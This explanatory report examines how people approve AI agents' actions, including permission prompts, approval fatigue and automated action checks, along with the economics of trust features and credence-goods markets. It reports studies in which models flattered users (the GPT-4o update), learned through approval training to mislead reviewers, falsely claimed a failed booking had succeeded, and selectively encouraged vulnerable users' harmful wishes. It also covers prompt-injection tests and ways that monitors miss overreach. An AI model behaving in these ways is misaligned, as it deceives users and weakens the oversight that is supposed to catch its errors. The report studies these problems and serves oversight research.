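Unlike a log, which is easy to ignore, a permission prompt stops the agent until someone answers. Users may face hundreds of prompts in a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent going and stop paying attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity called this a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

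In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled approval prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving the agents' actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. An action such as deleting a file or reading a password may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code may not reveal it.

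Knowing about the risks did not help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

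Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone does not show that users approve commands carelessly. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97% of them. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, since users often reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently. A user is more likely to have an opinion about how to build a web page than about a command that lists the files in a folder.

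Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned prompts off or set Claude Code not to prompt them again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that the user's settings had approved automatically.

To find out what effect the remaining approval prompts have, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. At some point in each session, one prompt's text changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

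The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic tested its automated check on the same commands. The check is a model that reviews an agent's actions and blocks those that appear destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check performed equally well throughout.

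Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why testers approved 83% of dangerous commands when they had seen few prompts. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have been reading them even at the start. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts would not solve either problem.

Human review also added little to the check. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed. If both had reviewed every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

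Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can only guess their *d′*. If they approved harmless commands at the rate ordinary users approve prompts, it was about 0.8. An earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's employees. If the newer version blocks a similar share, its *d′* is nearly 4, which would mean that it distinguishes harmful from harmless actions better than the testers did, rather than just blocking more of everything.

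The testers probably had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command without noticing, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they do so at work.

### Rules that people write for themselves

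Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

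One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automated reviewer that approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set one rule, "allow", "ask" or "never", before the day began for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The self-written rules stopped the fewest overreaching actions, at 40%, compared with 60% when people approved each action and 54% with the automated reviewer. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the gap between the rules and the automated reviewer could be due to chance. Yan also added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, but the pattern was similar among those who had joined before then.

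The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, only 10 of 35 people chose "never", although it would have stopped two unwanted actions and no required ones. Participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was an understandable choice.

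The high approval rate among people who had chosen "ask" is harder to explain. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. This may be partly because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But that cannot explain the whole gap, because 60% of all overreaching actions in the rules group went ahead, even with those blocked by a rule included in the total. Perhaps people who have written rules feel that they have already been careful enough. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable difference between the groups.

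### Why the two experiments differ

People asked to approve each action stopped 60% of the unwanted ones in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's. The results for automated reviewers also seem to conflict, at 54% and 89%.

| Arrangement | Who made the final decision | Unwanted actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | The tester | 13.6% |
| Anthropic, automated check | The model | 89% |
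| Yan, approval of each action | The participant | 60% |
| Yan, automated review | The participant, for everything the model flagged | 54% |
| Yan, self-written rules | The participant, unless a rule had settled it | 40% |

The professional testers did worse than the laypeople, so expertise cannot explain the difference between the two groups. The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or the recipient, so nobody had to interpret a command. People need no technical knowledge to recognize a $25 charge for a lounge pass they did not request.

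Unwanted actions were also much more common in Yan's study, making up seven of the 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of harmless ones. People who have just seen something suspicious tend to stay alert for more. Yan's participants also had nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task that each prompt interrupted.

The two studies also tested different kinds of unwanted action. Anthropic planted commands that nobody should approve, but some people may have liked the extra actions in Yan's study. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The group refused 68% of the overreaching actions other than the phone call. This difference makes Anthropic's result look even worse for human review, because its testers missed clearer mistakes.

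The two automated reviewers differ less than their percentages do. Anthropic's check blocked actions itself, but the reviewer in Yan's study, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, could only let an action through or ask the participant. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, and participants then approved 46% of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreaching actions, but also three of the 11 actions that the user needed.

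A popular compromise is for agents to ask people only about actions that are uncertain or have a high impact. Microsoft has argued for this, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Yan's automated reviewer worked in a similar way, cutting the prompts from 18 to ten, of which seven were for overreaching actions. People who saw those ten prompts did not examine them more critically than people who saw all 18. However, the prompts described the action in the same neutral words as in the other groups, so a product that explained why it was asking might do better.

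### Anthropic's interest and the outside tests

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published its data to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many customers. The change also makes the product more attractive, since agents can work for hours without interruption. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the check produce about 25% more code submissions. Its commercial interest does not make the data wrong, but Anthropic chose what to measure and publish.

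Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, though this is weaker evidence than the tester experiment. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The flagging system may also pick up more trivial incidents in one group than in the other, which would lower that group's share of serious ones.

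An earlier and more cautious post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The post calls the check arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The later experiment suggests that such people are rare, though its participants were hired testers rather than developers guarding their own systems.

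Anthropic also paid two outside firms to test the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial examples of harmful behaviour and shared some with Anthropic, which used them to improve the check. Apollo then tested the new version on examples Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the examples the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

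That is a sound way to test whether an improvement is real, because a company cannot tune its product to examples it does not have. Anthropic says that the share of missed examples fell from 12% to 7%, but this headline figure is weaker evidence because it combines the unseen examples with those the company had used to make the improvements.

The second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text from an outside source to redirect an agent. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the check on. By the 3/*n* rule, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, or up to about 4% if repeated runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way.

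This result is weak evidence of how well the check works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the same models with both the check and the permission prompts off. In the same test, 5.8% of attempts succeeded against a rival OpenAI product with its own automated review, which OpenAI updated shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

Neither firm compared the check with a human reviewer, so the claim that it is safer than human approval depends on the tester experiment and on the sessions that Anthropic graded itself. Anthropic also released both outside results in its announcement, and the value of such tests depends partly on the rules under which companies commission them.

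Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment suggests that permission prompts are a poor way to do this, although they record who approved a change and therefore who may be blamed for it. Reviewing diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, may work better. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Careful developers may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to refuse risky requests, but a diff at least gives reviewers something concrete to check.

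## Why sellers build features that raise trust more than reliability

A seller with an unreliable AI system can usually add links, a tidy plan or a progress summary as easily as a seller with a reliable one. If users then trust both systems more, some of that trust is unjustified, and the amount can be calculated using probability theory.

### How much trust a feature deserves

Suppose for simplicity that every system is either reliable or unreliable, and that a user wants to know which kind she has. Her prior odds are the odds of reliability she would give before seeing a feature, and her posterior odds are those she should give afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

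posterior odds of reliability = prior odds × P(feature shown | reliable) / P(feature shown | unreliable)

The likelihood ratio is the share of reliable systems that have a feature divided by the share of unreliable systems that have it. If 90% of reliable systems and 30% of unreliable ones have the feature, the ratio is 3, and seeing the feature should triple the odds that a system is reliable. If both kinds have it equally often, the ratio is 1 and seeing it should not change trust.

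Suppose a user thinks a system is 80% likely to be reliable, which is odds of 4 to 1. If she believes a feature is three times as common in reliable systems as in unreliable ones, seeing it raises her odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. If the feature is actually equally common in both, she should have stayed at 80%. Among 100 such systems, she would expect about 92 to be reliable when only 80 are.

The same rule applies to a single answer, with "correct" and "wrong" in place of "reliable" and "unreliable". A feature may help users judge an answer even if it doesn't help buyers choose a product. For example, any seller can colour doubtful numbers red, so buyers can't use the presence of this feature to choose between products. But if wrong numbers are more likely to be red than right ones, the colour helps users decide which numbers to check.

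A feature that only careful companies offer is good evidence of care, but it stops being good evidence once careless companies copy it. Users who learned to trust the feature early may not notice the change.

### Costly signals and cheap ones

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when such copying is not worthwhile. In its example, an employer cannot tell able workers, who are worth 2 to the firm, from less able ones, who are worth 1. Education does not make anyone more productive, but reaching level *y* costs able workers *y*/2 in money and effort and costs the others *y*.

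The employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker will skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, which means *y*\* > 1. An able worker will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education cost both groups *y*, no requirement could separate them, because it would have to be above 1 to keep less able workers out and below 1 to attract able ones.

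To indicate quality, a signal has to cost bad sellers more than good ones, not just be expensive. Most transparency features don't meet this condition because software produces them at almost no cost, whatever the quality of the system.

Showing bad links could become unprofitable if users checked links and left when they found a bad one. Suppose showing links earns the seller an extra *g* per answer, users check a share *k* of answers, and each user who finds a bad link costs the seller *L* in lost business. Showing bad links is unprofitable when *k* × *L* > *g*. If users check one answer in ten, roughly the share in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, *L* must be more than ten times *g* for bad links to lose the seller money.

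Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies similar reasoning to AI companies' public commitments. A company can easily state ethical principles without changing its behaviour. A more demanding signal is harder to fake, but a company may be unable to keep it up if its competitors don't do the same.

AI has already made one signal easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a website, applicants used to spend time tailoring their proposals to each job. Galdin and Silbert (2025) found in *Making Talk Cheap* that a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Tailoring also predicted whether the applicant would complete the job. After language models spread, it no longer did, and employers gave it much less weight.

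Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation used a model fitted to data from before language models, so these figures estimate how much the signal mattered rather than what happened when it weakened.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of an automatic proposal writer on the same site in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a proposal and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting within the first month. The drop was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores, and the researchers found no change in overall hiring or job completion.

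Buyers can therefore learn quickly to ignore a cue that has become easy to produce. But these employers had unusually good opportunities to learn. The average job attracted about 51 bids, so an employer could compare many proposals, and could later see whether the chosen worker finished the job. Someone using a single AI assistant has no other assistant to compare it with, and often cannot tell whether its answers were right.

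### Rewarding what one can measure

Sellers can raise trust without improving reliability by adding cues that take little effort to produce. Incentives inside companies help explain why sellers might do this without intending to mislead anyone.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is about workers who divide their attention between several tasks. If a factory pays by the piece and cannot easily measure quality, its workers may produce more pieces of lower quality. Teachers paid by their students' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

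In a simple model, a product team earns *a* for each hour it spends making a system more appealing and *b* for each hour making it more reliable. Both kinds of work are equally tiring. If *a* is greater than *b*, the team does best by spending every hour on appeal. Raising *a* may therefore make the product less reliable, even though nobody is rewarded for reducing reliability.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it. A fixed wage can be better than any bonus. Another solution is to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. An AI company could do this by giving its reliability testers the power to block a release and not judging them by sales.

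Companies can measure appeal within days with A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. If users rate 50,000 answers from each of two versions, and like 80% of the answers from one and 81% from the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Now suppose that the new, more popular version makes two serious errors in every 10,000 answers, the old version makes one, and users notice one error in five. The company would expect users to notice about two errors in the new version and one in the old. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the new version would still win the test despite making twice as many serious errors.

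### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described one such case. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

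OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. Several reward signals score the model's responses on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

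In OpenAI's A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version of the model. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

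OpenAI tells users that it tracks how often they come back. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came for, and that their return shows the product is useful. This inference is reasonable when users can judge the result, as with a letter or an image. With medical or legal advice, people may return because the advice sounded good.

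The case fits the multitask theory well, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. Flattery also isn't a transparency feature, although people judge whether to trust a system partly by its writing style.

OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because flattery is visible in the text. An update that made the model invent slightly more legal precedents, without changing its tone, might have lasted much longer. The company has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability even when A/B tests look good.

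Some users continued to prefer the agreeable model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users, roughly 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate (2026), still used it every day. Some protested, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI went ahead with its plan, so popularity with a small group does not always decide what a company offers.

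Companies publish little about how they choose links, confidence marks, summaries and other transparency features, or whether they compare designs by how many errors users catch. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is a rare exception. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, reviewed over 100 publications on AI and society and found a growing tendency to treat trust as a resource needed for adoption, rather than as an expectation that a system will be reliable. But most of the publications were academic papers and government documents, which provide little evidence of how product teams make decisions.

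### Training models on approval

A company that trains a model on human approval may make the answers themselves more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people, or a program imitating them, would rate highly.

One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Another wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten programming students, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

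| Task | Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | General preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Two simple tests, imitating how people check code | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

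Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests, even when it was wrong. Models that were instead trained on correctness misled people much less often.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the question-answering experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, ICLR Blogposts). The training software had cut the stories so short that, for about 87% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that scored the answers did not receive the stories. Training therefore gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

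When the critics gave the full stories to both a newer model and the scoring program, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human evaluations. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, which may have affected the programming experiment too.

The corrected experiment suggests that training on approval can improve accuracy if the judge can check the answer. The original shows what can happen if the judge can't, as is usual with credence goods. But the original also hid the story from the model, whereas a real AI system often has information that its user lacks. Neither version tested a well-informed model with a poorly informed judge.

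Williams, Carroll and colleagues came closer to that situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small open model on thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

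In a therapy task, the researchers made only some users likely to reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the others suitable advice. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Adding safety examples to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests.

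The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what approval training can produce, not how often it does so in real products. It also suggests that a transparency feature would have helped if it had shown users the booking tool's error message. They would probably have given a claim of success a bad rating, so training would not have reinforced it.

### The case for encouraging adoption

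Distrust can also do harm. If an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the alternative, a feature that persuades more people to use it may prevent mistakes, even if the feature is uninformative. Anthropic's automated check is a possible example, since it stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Krüger and Wilson cite the French politician Cédric Villani, who warned in a 2018 report that widespread distrust could hold back AI and its benefits.

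Competition might also discipline sellers, because a company that disappoints customers loses their repeat business. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from repeated use. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. In the earlier conversations, the assistant had been right every time for some participants and wrong every time for others.

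When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no benefit from a good record. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

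Most people have far more than five conversations with a real assistant, but the tested assistant also made errors far more often than most real products do. If people cannot recognise an adviser that is always wrong, they are unlikely to recognise one that is wrong once in 1,000 answers. Sellers therefore gain repeat business from reliability mainly where users find out whether the answers were right.

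Large corporate buyers can test reliability themselves. A company can pay experts to grade 300 outputs before it signs a contract, and if all of them are correct, the 3/*n* rule excludes failure rates above about 1%. The company can also compare rival products on its own work. On Freelancer.com, experienced employers adjusted most to the new proposals, which suggests that practised buyers learn faster.

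But a corporate buyer may not be the one harmed by errors. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant suffers most of the harm, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. Managers who choose software may also judge it by its price and by how many employees use it, much as its seller does.

### When tuning for adoption is harmful

A feature that raises trust without improving discrimination can affect harm in two ways. It attracts new users, who may be better or worse off than with the alternative, and it may lead existing users to check less. For one task per person, the expected change in the number of harmful errors is

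*U* × *e* × (*k* − *k*′) + *M* × (*e* × (1 − *k*′) − *h*)

Here *U* is the number of existing users, *M* the number of new ones and *e* the system's error rate. Users catch a share *k* of errors before the feature is added and *k*′ after it, and *h* is the rate of harmful errors with the alternative. The first term counts errors that existing users no longer catch. The second compares the new users' errors with those they would have suffered with the alternative.

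Suppose 60 of 100 people use an AI system that is wrong 4% of the time, and they catch half of its errors. The other 40 use an alternative that produces harmful errors 6% of the time. A new feature then persuades ten of those 40 to switch.

| | AI users | Share of AI errors caught | Harmful errors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feature | 60 | 50% | 3.6 |
| After, with the same amount of checking | 70 | 50% | 3.2 |
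| After, with no checking | 70 | 0% | 4.6 |

The feature reduces harm as long as users still catch more than about 36% of the errors. This threshold is higher for a product that most people already use. If 90 people use it and the feature attracts only two more, users must still catch about 48%. The argument for encouraging trust in a good product therefore weakens as the product spreads.

If users could never catch the errors, extra trust cannot reduce useful checking, so the first term is zero. Tuning for adoption is then harmful unless the system is safer than the alternative. Users of a credence good cannot tell whether it is safer, but the seller may know.

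The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. An agent that can delete a company's records may make fewer errors than an employee and still do more damage, so the comparison has to weigh each error by how much damage it does.

A seller can observe *M* within days, but to learn how many errors users catch, it must plant known errors or have experts check a sample of what users accepted. Either method would let a company reward its teams for helping users notice mistakes. The company could still lose customers by doing so, as it might by adding the first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested.

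## The economics of credence goods: a worked market

Sellers of credence goods can have reason to be honest even if helping customers notice mistakes loses them business. In a simple model of such a market, competing sellers behave honestly if buyers can either see which service they received or count on the seller to solve their problem. When economists ran this market with real people, guaranteeing buyers a solution worked about as well as the model predicted, but letting them see the service hardly helped. The difference matters for AI because an agent's log mostly offers the weaker protection, showing users what the agent did.

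### Three kinds of mistreatment

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer use the example of a car with a leaking cooler. If the car needs a new cooler and the mechanic replaces only a gasket, the leak soon returns. This is *undertreatment*, a service too weak to solve the buyer's problem. If a new gasket would have been enough and the mechanic fits a new cooler, this is *overtreatment*, a costlier service than the buyer needed. *Overcharging* is billing for more than the seller provided, such as charging for a cooler after fitting a gasket.

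Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. Overcharging at first only moves money from the owner to the mechanic, but people who fear it may put off repairs or avoid mechanics altogether. Of the three, the owner can directly notice only undertreatment.

### The rules of the market

Economists had published many models of credence goods markets before 2006, and models that looked similar often led to opposite conclusions. That year, Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that a single model could reproduce most of these results with a few changes to its assumptions. The numbers below come from a later experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reuse them to study AI sellers.

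Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, but the buyer does not know which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one nothing. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6, and a seller without customers gets nothing.

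The market then runs in four steps:

1. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers.
2. Each buyer compares the prices and either picks a seller or stays out.
3. The seller examines the buyer and learns for certain, at no cost, how big the problem is.
4. The seller provides one of the treatments and charges one of the posted prices.

A buyer who has picked a seller must accept the treatment and pay. Everyone cares only about their own money, but sellers who would earn the same by cheating treat the buyer honestly.

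The right treatment costs 2 half the time and 6 half the time, or 4 on average. An honest deal therefore creates an average gain of 10 − 4 = 6 for the buyer and seller to share.

### No protection

Without any protection for buyers, sellers can provide either treatment and charge either price. They earn most by always providing the cheap treatment and always charging the higher price, *p*. Buyers expect this. The cheap treatment solves their problem half the time, so their average gain is

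0.5 × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*.

Buyers stay out unless this is at least 1.6, so *p* can be at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. A seller earns 1 by charging 3 and nothing by charging 2, so competition cannot push the price below 3.

At a price of 3, buyers gain 2 on average. Those with a small problem gain 7, and those with a big problem lose 3. Every buyer with a big problem leaves with it unsolved, although solving it would cost 6 and be worth 10. Buyer and seller together gain an average of 3 per deal, half of what they could gain.

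Sellers cannot escape this by promising to do better. If one charged 7 and promised the expensive treatment when necessary, buyers would expect to pay 7 for the cheap treatment.

### Verifiability

*Verifiability* means the buyer can see which treatment the seller provided, but not whether it was the right one. Sellers then cannot overcharge, but they can still provide too much or too little treatment.

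Sellers now provide whichever treatment has the larger mark-up, which is its price minus its cost. Buyers know the costs, so they can predict from a seller's prices which treatment the seller will provide.

| Prices | Treatment provided | Lowest profitable prices | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger mark-up on the cheap treatment | Always cheap | 3 for the cheap one | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Larger mark-up on the expensive treatment | Always expensive | 7 for the expensive one | 10 − 7 = 3 |
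| Equal mark-ups | The right one | 3 and 7 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

With prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 from either treatment and has no reason to provide the wrong one. Buyers pay 5 on average and gain 5. They avoid any seller with unequal mark-ups, so competition forces all sellers to set prices at which they lose no profit by being honest.

Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all jobs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer interpret as possible evidence of equal mark-ups.

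### Liability

In these models, *liability* means that the seller must provide a treatment that solves the problem, which rules out undertreatment. If buyers cannot see which treatment they got, sellers gain nothing from overtreatment, because they can charge for the expensive treatment without providing it. Sellers therefore provide the cheapest treatment that works and always charge the higher price.

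Buyers ignore the lower price because they know they will never pay it, so the market effectively has one price. Treatment costs 4 on average, and the lowest profitable price is 5. At that price, the seller loses 1 on each big problem and earns 3 on each small one. Buyers gain 10 − 5 = 5, the same as with verifiability.

Sellers in this market overcharge every buyer with a small problem whenever they post two different prices. This doesn't harm buyers on average, because competition ties the higher price to the average cost. As with insurance, buyers with small problems help pay for those with big ones.

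If buyers have both kinds of protection, only overtreatment remains possible. Sellers have no reason to overtreat as long as the mark-up on the expensive treatment is no larger than on the cheap one. Taxi fares roughly follow this rule, because the fixed part of the fare makes many short trips more profitable for drivers than one long detour.

The seller earns a profit of 1 only because prices must be whole numbers. If sellers could charge fractional prices, competition would push prices down to 2 and 6 with verifiability, and to 4 with liability.

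### When the assumptions fail

Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume all buyers are equally likely to have a big problem. If some are more likely than others to have one, a seller without competitors can profit by offering them different terms. Buyers who expect a small problem pay for an honest diagnosis. The others get the expensive treatment at a discount but no real diagnosis, though some of them don't need the treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this to computer makers that sell a few models cheaply through warehouses and the full range through dealers who give advice. Competition prevents such schemes by pushing prices down to cost.

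They also assume that buyers cannot take a diagnosis to another seller. This matters when sellers are liable and charge a uniform price. Buyers with small problems then pay more than it costs to treat them, so a rival could attract them with a lower price if they were free to leave after the diagnosis.

Suppose that sellers can charge fractions, so the uniform price is 4, and that every diagnosis costs the buyer 0.5 in time and trouble. A specialist offers to fix small problems for 2.5 and sends everyone else away. A buyer who goes straight to an ordinary seller pays 4.5 in total. One who tries the specialist first pays, on average,

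0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 4) = 4.

All buyers therefore start with the specialist, so ordinary sellers see only big problems and have to raise their price to 6. Competition among specialists lowers the price for small problems to 2. Buyers end up paying 4.75 on average, more than the original 4.5, because half of them now need two diagnoses. With these numbers, the uniform price breaks down whenever a diagnosis costs the buyer less than 2.

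Car repair works partly like this, with backyard garages fixing minor faults and certified dealers handling the rest. Second opinions are especially easy to get with AI, since a user can send the same request to another model within seconds. A company that charged one price for every coding job might therefore attract mostly hard ones.

Verifiability doesn't have this weakness, because each price reflects the cost of its treatment. But it depends on buyers knowing the sellers' costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. A buyer who doesn't know that the treatments cost 2 and 6 can't tell that prices of 3 and 7 make the seller honest.

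### The market with real people

Dulleck and colleagues tested the predictions with 936 students, who earned 14 euros on average. Each student spent 16 rounds as either a buyer or a seller, in groups of four buyers and four sellers. The researchers switched four features on or off, making 16 versions of the market: liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. With competition, buyers chose among the four sellers; otherwise the computer assigned them one. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.

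The table shows the versions with neither competition nor reputation. Sellers in the experiment also received 1.6 if they did not trade. The theory therefore predicts no trade without protection, because buyers would pay at most 3 and a seller would earn only 1 at that price. With liability, verifiability or both, it predicts that everyone trades and gets the right treatment.

| Protection | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Big problems undertreated | Small problems overcharged |
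|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability brought the market close to the prediction. Verifiability made no reliable difference to trade, undertreatment or total gains, and adding it to liability did not help either. Overtreatment was rare, at no more than 6% in any of these four versions.

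The unprotected market did better than predicted, partly because some sellers were honest without any financial reason to be. About 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in every round.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer opened their 2006 article with the common advice to have a mechanic put the replaced part in the boot of the car. In their 2011 paper with Matthias Sutter, they conceded that this could not be an effective remedy.

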